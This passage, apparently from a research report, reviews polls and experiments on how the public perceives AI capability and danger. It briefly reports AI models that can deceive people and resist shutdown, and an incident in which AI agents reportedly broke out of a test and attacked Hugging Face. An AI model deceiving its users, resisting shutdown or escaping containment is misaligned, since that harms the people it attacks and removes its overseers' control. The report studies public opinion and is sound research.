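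That is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the affect heuristic. But the heuristic is a tendency, and it would still hold if people who expected valuable outcomes were less likely than others to expect harmful ones, which can only be checked with the individual answers. The totals do show that a single score for "attitude to AI" would misdescribe a fair number of people.

### Incidents, warnings and capability

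People polled in September 2026 may have been reacting to the summer's break-ins, the letter from employees of frontier companies, calls for a slowdown from the heads of those companies, or the greater capability of newer models. The incidents and warnings came within a few weeks of one another, and for most of the September questions, pollsters had asked nothing comparable in June.

As in 2023, the causes were connected. A weaker model could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and executives cited such capabilities in their warnings. Pollsters may have added to the alarm. Quinnipiac opened its September announcement with the recent warnings about rogue agents and chose survey subjects that reflected the news.

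Data centres had also become an issue in several major races before the November midterms, according to the Associated Press, and opposition to them had been rising since the spring. Anger about electricity bills may have made some voters more willing to believe other bad things about AI. Or voters may have treated the two subjects separately, as Annenberg's respondents seem to have done when they turned against data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

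The difference between liberals and conservatives is the best clue in these polls to why concern rose. YouGov found that concern about extinction had risen by 19 points in one group and not at all in the other, although both had lived through the same incidents and could use the same models. More capable models may have been necessary for the rise, but they cannot explain why it occurred in only one group. The explanation probably involves something on which the groups differ, such as the news they follow, how much they trust technology companies, or what they think of a president who had promised not to slow AI down.

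## What people know about what AI can do

Public opinion of AI barely changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, except on data centres. This may be because few people knew what the model could do. Nearly all adults in the United States and Britain have heard of AI, and about half use chatbots, but pollsters have seldom tested whether people know what AI can do.

### Awareness and use since 2023

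In the summer of 2023, 90% of American adults told Pew that they had heard at least a little about AI. That share had little room to grow, so the later increases were in the share who had heard "a lot" and the share who used AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures on use.

| American adults who… | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had heard or read "a lot" about AI | 33% | – | 47% | – |
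| had used ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| used any AI chatbot | – | 33% | – | 49% |

Until 2025 Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. In 2026 it asked about ChatGPT along with other chatbots, so the new wording could explain part of the latest rise. But the earlier rise, from 18% to 34%, happened before the wording changed.

In February 2026, 24% of American adults used a chatbot every day and 51% didn't use one at all. The most common purpose was searching for information (42%), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

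Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 97% were aware of AI and that 56% had used, in the past three months, a system that produces human-like text or speech. The department chose addresses at random, and about a fifth of the adults living at them replied. This was the survey's first year, so it can't show a trend.

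How much people thought they knew about AI varied widely with age. Among 16- to 19-year-olds, 84% said they knew a lot or a fair amount, compared with 48% of people aged 55 to 64 and 9% of those aged 85 or over. These are self-ratings, and a teenager who uses a chatbot for homework may rate her knowledge highly without knowing what other models can do.

Much of what people see about AI is brief. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. About six in ten came across a search page with an AI-generated summary, but few often visited pages mainly about AI. The data cover only web browsers, so they exclude television news and chatbot apps.

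### Quizzes about AI

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Pew asked 11,004 Americans to identify uses of AI in six everyday settings. Of these, 68% knew that fitness trackers can use AI to analyse exercise and sleep, and 51% knew that email services use it to filter spam. Only 30% got all six right. The quiz tested whether people could recognise AI, which is a different skill from judging what the best models can do.

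Some researchers ask even easier questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, includes three multiple-choice items on AI. In one, respondents choose which company is known for developing AI from Anthropic, a shipping company, a mining company and an insurer. Someone could get all three items right without knowing anything about what AI can currently do.

Pollsters have also asked people how a chatbot produces its answers. The model builds an answer piece by piece, predicting each one from patterns it learned in training. In a Pew quiz of May 2023, about a third of Americans chose a similar description. In a 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. At most 34% could have chosen a correct answer,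 so there is no sign that understanding spread as use grew, though the two surveys offered different choices.

*AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) reports that 21.5% of teachers in a survey of 132 described ChatGPT as mainly searching the internet or a database. That description is less wrong than it was in 2023, because many chatbots can now search the web before answering.

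People who think of a chatbot as a database may underestimate its danger. A database can return only what somebody has put into it, so they have little reason to expect a chatbot to find a software flaw that nobody had recorded. Knowing that a model works by predicting the next word is not much of a guide to its abilities either, though that description can sound like a reason not to worry.

### A test of current capabilities

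*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a more direct test. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and has an interest in showing that people who know more about AI want stricter control of it.

The survey firm listed 16 abilities and asked whether AI already had each one, would gain it within a certain number of years, or would never have it. Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

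Bryson Gillette called the public's knowledge "broad, but not deep". It put 24% of people in a high-knowledge group (12 or more correct out of 16), 61% in a moderate group (8 to 11) and 15% in a low group. These labels are generous, because a "moderate" score can reflect very little knowledge. If each item is effectively a yes-or-no question about whether AI can do something now, someone guessing at random would average 8 and would land in the moderate group or above 60% of the time. The public did better than chance, since guessing would put only 4% of people in the high group.

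People's ratings of their own AI knowledge were a poor guide to their scores. In the high group, 45% described their knowledge as basic and 35% as working knowledge, nearly the same as in the moderate group (42% and 31%). The high group also used AI about as much as everyone else. People in the low group were more likely than average never to have used AI tools, but their use was otherwise typical. Frequent AI use therefore seems to teach people little about the abilities on this list.

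High scorers were more worried about AI that far exceeds human performance. Seventy-nine per cent of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of low scorers. The test itself may create part of this link, because someone who distrusts AI will tend to answer that it can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and both answers are marked correct. Low scorers were also less impressed by AI's benefits. Asked about AI as good as human experts, 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, compared with 91% of high scorers. Low scorers may simply have been less engaged with the subject, or less willing to take a position on it.

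### What people notice when AI fails

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, examines what people know about how generative AI can go wrong. Its 960 American participants each received one of 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. In another, a journalist's colleague uses it to write convincing false news about a train crash. Half of the participants read only the first part of their scenario and said what might go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was to happen in real life.

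People asked to name an AI failure mostly described bad answers. About 27% of the responses mentioned invented facts, and 28% mentioned other poor output. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although reported incidents often involve both. When they explained their general opinion of AI's capabilities, 55% made only positive comments. One described AI as "non biased and fact based".

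People can fail to think of a danger themselves but still believe in it when it is described to them. Participants who read about a misuse often found it very plausible, and everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays rated this as very likely. The researchers acknowledge that the study's design may also have hidden some awareness of misuse, because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves doing harm.

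The participants had volunteered on a website that pays people to take part in research, and they used AI more than most Americans. Among them, 93% used AI tools, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of adults in Pew's survey that year. Since these participants seldom thought of misuse, other people may think of it even less, though non-users in the study were more likely to mention data collection. DSIT's survey fits the main finding, since British adults given a list of risks most often chose inaccurate information (74%).

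The study covers only the failures of ordinary chatbots, so it cannot show whether people know what frontier models can do. But it suggests why they might not. People learn most readily from mistakes they can see in an answer, and those mistakes make AI look unreliable rather than powerful.

### Forecasts and results

Forecasts of a measured result can be checked later, unlike most opinions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of task at which a model is likely to succeed four times out of five, so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

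| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Weeks later, on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year.

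The May result was still 18 minutes below the experts' forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', so it did not prove either group wrong, but both forecasts were probably too low. According to METR, the 80% horizon has followed a trend very similar to that of the 50% horizon. Even at the older, slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would rise from 3.1 hours to 3.5 in a little over five weeks, and more than seven months of the year remained. Mythos may have been ahead of the trend, in which case the next increase could take longer. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still reporting rapid improvement in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

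The forecasts for eight hours seem even more cautious. The public's two medians imply that the horizon would double in about eight months, then take about ten more years to rise from three hours to eight. The experts' medians also imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. These medians come from separate questions, so any given respondent may not have held both views. Perhaps many people can project a recent number a few months ahead, but for longer forecasts rely on a general sense that big changes take decades.

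People who study these trends closely have also underestimated AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts its author's guess in early 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. The record was then about five hours. Mythos reached at least 16 hours by May.

The public sometimes expects faster change than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, respondents predicted when there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion with five or fewer full-time employees each. The public's median prediction was 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'.

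However, the public's view of how important AI will be changed less than that of experts and superforecasters during nine months of rapid progress. The institute asks people to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

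People who underestimated METR's results may be less mistaken about everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR has also found that models do worse on messy tasks. People who have watched a chatbot struggle with their own work have some reason to expect slow progress, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the danger of cyberattacks, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

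### Danger without superior intelligence

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% called both likely.

Their answers may be consistent, because AI would not have to outsmart people to be involved in a catastrophe. Terrorists could use it to help make a virus, or an army could trust a faulty system with its nuclear weapons. Misuse was also the greater worry in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, and someone worried about misuse can fear AI a great deal and still think it less intelligent than a person.

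"Intelligence" may also mean different things to respondents and to researchers. Some people probably count emotions, common sense or moral judgement as part of intelligence, and doubt that a machine will ever have them. They could still accept that AI will beat humans at programming, science and military planning.

It is also possible that many of these opinions are weakly held. Bryson Gillette's survey, completed less than a month before the Yahoo poll, found that 67% expected companies to develop "superhuman AI" and 23% expected something to prevent it. If both polls described the public accurately, at least 28% of Americans would have believed both that superhuman AI was coming and that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. The surveys prepared people differently. Bryson Gillette first told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI and that many researchers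 thought it could arrive soon after AI matched human experts. That short description may have been enough to change the answers of people who had never considered the question.

Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking people who expect AI to destroy humanity how they think it would happen. The totals alone do not show whether these people imagine a superintelligence, a human enemy or nothing specific. People may feel unsafe even if they do not believe AI can surpass human intelligence.

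### An outdated picture of the frontier

Most people's experience of AI comes from products that are well behind the frontier. Even enthusiastic customers could not try Mythos Preview. Companies also limit how much computing a free account can use, and the strongest models need a lot of it. By August 2025, OpenAI had offered reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for nearly a year. That month Sam Altman wrote on X that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using them on a given day before the launch of GPT-5, and that 7% did afterward. Among Plus subscribers, the share rose from 7% to 24%.

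People also miss progress because of the tasks they choose. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% of American adults had used AI to look up an answer, but only 29% had used it for work. An older model can answer a simple question about as well as a newer one. A person would notice the growth in METR's time horizons only by giving a model hours of technical work, which few people have reason to do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but reading a summary of opening hours doesn't show them that another model can take over a simulated company network.

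It is harder to show that these limits mislead people. The disappointment with GPT-5 and the slight fall in Gallup respondents' ratings of AI's abilities in 2026 could both reflect an outdated picture of AI, but people may also have become harder to impress, or noticed more mistakes as they used AI more.

Researchers could test this properly by asking free users, subscribers and non-users the same questions about what the best models can do, then comparing their answers with the models' test results. Pew's published figures show which brands people use (44% use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude), but not whether they pay. In the Carnegie Mellon study, people who used AI more had a higher opinion of its capabilities, but that could also be because people who already thought highly of AI chose to use it more.

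Even people who follow AI tests closely don't see results for all of the most capable models. METR warns that its list of time horizons is not a complete record of these models, because it has limited staff and can take a long time to publish a result. In August 2026, the list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### What officials know

There is very little comparable evidence about officials. None of the quizzes above has separate results for legislators, ministers or civil servants, so they don't show whether officials know more than the public. Local American officials reported how well informed they felt in a 2023 survey, and national security practitioners gave their opinion of senior officials in a 2026 survey, but neither survey tested knowledge.

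The best hint of what lawmakers know comes from ControlAI's briefings. Many British lawmakers there were surprised that AI can deceive users and resist shutdown, the same two abilities that most Americans failed to recognise in Bryson Gillette's survey. This suggests that lawmakers may have the same gaps in knowledge as the public, though the account comes from the campaign itself. Asking a few hundred legislators and their staff the survey's 16 questions would provide much better evidence.

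## Experiments on what makes people see AI as dangerous

Few people know what the best AI models can do, but learning more might not make them more afraid. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, Americans who knew more about current capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation, but distrust of technology companies could have affected both their knowledge scores and their views on regulation.

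Polls repeated over time have a similar weakness, because AI capability, use and public warnings all grew in the same years, which makes their effects on opinion hard to separate. To measure the effect of capability directly, researchers would need to know what Americans would have thought if AI had stopped improving after GPT-4, which they can't observe.

Random assignment lets researchers create comparable groups. Suppose they recruit 1,000 adults and randomly divide them into two groups of 500. One group reads a paragraph about an AI model taking over a simulated company network, which is the treatment. The other, the control group, reads nothing. Afterwards, 50% of the treatment group and 44% of the control group say AI is dangerous. Because the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, the 6-point difference, called the effect size, is an estimate of the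 paragraph's effect. However, groups this small can easily differ by up to about 6 points by chance, so this result would be inconclusive.

If people answer on a scale, the effect size is the difference between the groups' average answers. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide that difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

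### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the Bletchley summit complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk has that effect on individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

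Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about threats to humanity, one about immediate harms to society and one about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown.

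| | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 (US) | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
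| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the effects of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 are clear. These are modest, since a rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and nobody else moving.

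The "can cause" questions asked how likely AI was to cause a harm *or* be capable of causing it, so someone who gave a higher answer may have come to expect a catastrophe or only to think one possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

If extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, they should lower readers' ratings of those harms. The only negative effect was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Based on Study 3's published significance levels, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

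This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about bias or misinformation, at least immediately afterwards. But participants could rate both risks as serious, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The experiments therefore don't refute the critics at Bletchley, who were complaining mainly about governments. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made only the limited claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

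### Longer warnings

Longer texts may change people's views more than headlines, which are a weak treatment. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data were an estimated 147,000 times more likely if these views had changed than if they had not. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

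The very large number means only that the change was not due to chance. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, without a control group. They also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control the second time, so the fall in confidence may partly reflect the change in questions.

Their main experiment compared randomly assigned groups to test whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, for instance by saying that nobody knows how models "think". The wording made little or no difference among the 718 participants.

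In October 2025 a survey for the website Clearer Thinking found no such rise in overall concern. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 403 Americans rated their general concern about AI, read about 16 possible dangers and rated it again. The dangers included things AI could already do, such as cloning a child's voice to deceive a parent. This study had no control group either. At the start, 55% of participants already expressed high concern about AI's effect on society, so the list may have told them little that was new. Superintelligence came 13th of the 16 dangers, well behind misinformation and scams.

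Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, because warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They work in advocacy and communications, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. Their advice fits the ratings in the other studies, but people may agree more with a message about something they already fear without becoming more afraid.

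### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

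The median estimate of the probability of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and a few people moving up can shift the median to the next range, 20 points higher. Most of the audience (61%) chose the same range both times, while 33% moved up and 7% moved down.

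| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups gave similar estimates before the event, so their later differences seem to have arisen during the hour. Newcomers had more to learn from the talk, but they may also have been easier to persuade, and the survey can't separate these effects. The fall among experts comes from two people.

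The self-selected audience was probably more willing than most people to accept the argument. Its starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The comparison also omits about half of the people in the room, some of whom may have left because they were unconvinced.

The poll also had no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, though the poll was anonymous. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time, an hour after first answering it. Kestin and Soares could have avoided this second problem by asking a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half only afterwards. They acknowledge that a single event with one speaker is a poor guide to how other audiences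 would react.

### Demonstrations and forecasts

Few experiments vary what people believe about AI's capability. None seems to have shown people test results for frontier models, such as METR's time horizons, and then measured how dangerous they think AI is. The closest experiments are about jobs.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for limits on automation, a universal basic income or money for retraining. Taken together, the people given a forecast were modestly more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ.

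The title of UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* is misleading. The experiment showed that the date given for AI's advances made little difference to how much people worried, but they can be worried whatever the date. About three-quarters of Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which left little room for more pessimism. Participants who read about rapid progress did predict somewhat earlier automation, so they took in at least part of what they read.

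In 2025, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the task most central to their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Its one-sentence summary of the study leaves out the size and direction of the effect, and whether the videos made AI seem more dangerous or more useful.

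In a 2022 experiment, Zhang found that telling people about the risk of automation changed their beliefs about that risk but not which policies they wanted. In another experiment that year, Gallego and colleagues found that similar information raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes both and notes that people often do not act on information they receive in a survey, even when direct experience would change their behaviour.

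Political arguments had clearer effects than forecasts did. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements from a fictional politician. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised that support by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements contained promises as well as predictions, so the experiment did not test the effect of information about AI capabilities alone. The effects are also on what people said they wanted, which may not match what they do. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did.

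### Using a chatbot

People who use AI are more positive about it, but they may have chosen to use it because they were already positive. Haslberger and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

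Participants in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The margin of error for groups of this size is about 6 points, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

Using ChatGPT did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. On average, it also did not change their fear of losing out to someone with better technical skills, though that fear fell from 13% to 7% among women and rose slightly, from 8% to 10%, among men. The ChatGPT group also became more supportive of government retraining. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to gain from AI themselves but thought others might lose.

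All the participants already had accounts, though 23% said they never used them. People new to chatbots might react more strongly. The tasks were also ones ChatGPT could help with, and participants could learn little from half an hour of useful help about what a more capable model could do to a bank's computers.

*What is Work For?* (2026), which compares workers in several countries, suggests that using AI does not necessarily lower every kind of worry. In Denmark, and especially in India, workers who actively used AI at work saw more threat to their own jobs (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less threat to society (by 0.17). Nobody assigned these workers to use AI, so their occupations may explain part of the pattern. Still, a person who watches AI do her work could reasonably become more worried about her job while thinking AI is good for the country.

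### A description of a real incident

In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares a first round on 28 and 29 July with a second on 13 and 20 August.

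The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The firm reported that this had a sizable persuasive effect, and that future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

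These results are weak evidence of how much the incident itself persuaded people. Engagious doesn't name its client, and it doesn't report the number of participants or any dial scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was or whether it was due to chance. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI made people dumber with one that AI was "dehumanizing." The new argument scored much better, and people who liked the opening may have been more receptive to the rest.

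Dial tests record people's reactions as they hear a message, and those reactions can fade by the next day. Members of a focus group may also influence one another. The firm was looking for a story that would win support for safety rules, and it describes the opposing script as full of weak arguments. Stronger arguments might have undone some of the persuasion.

The results may explain why YouGov found that concern about extinction rose among liberals but not conservatives between 2023 and September 2026. Executives had been issuing warnings since 2023, and in the focus groups only liberals found these convincing. The incident seemed to persuade conservatives in the groups too, but those YouGov polled may not have heard of it. An experiment could test this by showing the warnings or the incident to randomly chosen liberals and conservatives.

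### How the four influences compare

The four influences are capability information, real incidents, expert warnings and personal use. The table lists the most relevant study for each. A dash means there is no published result to compare.

| Influence | Perceived danger | Perceived benefit | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability information (Menon and Zhang) | No change from earlier dates; slightly more concern about unemployment from any forecast | – | No change |
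| Real incident (Engagious) | Catastrophe more plausible, including to conservatives; no figures | – | High in both rounds |
| Expert and media warnings (Hoes and Gilardi) | Up by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | – | – |
| Personal use (Haslberger and colleagues) | Threat to humanity down by 7 to 10 points | Up by 5 to 8 points | Down by 7 to 10 points |

Only the effects of warnings and personal use can be roughly converted to the same scale. If about half of the British participants thought AI a serious threat, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the fall of 7 to 10 percentage points after using a chatbot is 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations. Answers on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of 1 to 1.3 points, which would make the effect of the extinction headlines about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The two effects are therefore probably similar in size and opposite in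 direction, and both are small. However, half an hour with a chatbot is a much longer treatment than five headlines, and outside an experiment people use chatbots for months but see warnings only from time to time.

Information about what AI can do seems to have the weakest effect, partly because researchers have tested it so little. People's reactions to a forecast about jobs are poor evidence of how they would react to learning that a model can attack computer networks. Incidents may have the strongest effect of the four, since an account of one apparently persuaded conservatives after warnings had failed to. Ranking incidents first depends on a single study that gives no numbers.

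Support for regulation may be hard to raise because it is already high. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, most people preferred binding oversight however the survey framed the issue, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch. Engagious found that people supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. An experiment may therefore change how dangerous people think AI is without changing their support for regulation.

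### Which expectation fits best

Menon and Zhang's results suggest that news of faster AI progress does not make people more alarmed about jobs. In the ChatGPT experiment, people who saw the model do useful work became less worried about humanity. Together, these findings suggest that the public does not treat growing capability as a reason for alarm, as AI testers do. But neither experiment showed anyone a dangerous capability.

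The affect heuristic, by which people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling, predicted the main result of the ChatGPT experiment. Perceived benefit rose and perceived threat fell, although nobody had told participants anything about safety. The heuristic explains the results on jobs less well, because a more positive feeling towards AI should also have made people less afraid of losing their jobs.

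The idea that people respond to events and warnings has the most support, from the extinction headlines, the Doomsday packet, the Harvard talk and the focus groups. Only the extinction headlines were tested against a control group. Not every warning works, since the list of 16 dangers changed nothing, and conservatives' reaction to the technology executives suggests that the source matters.

People who found the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face frightening may have been reacting to the agents' skill, to their disobedience or to the fact that the victim was real. Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning people to read an account of the attack, an account of Claude Mythos Preview taking over a simulated network on its testers' instructions, or neither. If both accounts caused similar alarm, capability alone would be enough to frighten people who learn about it.
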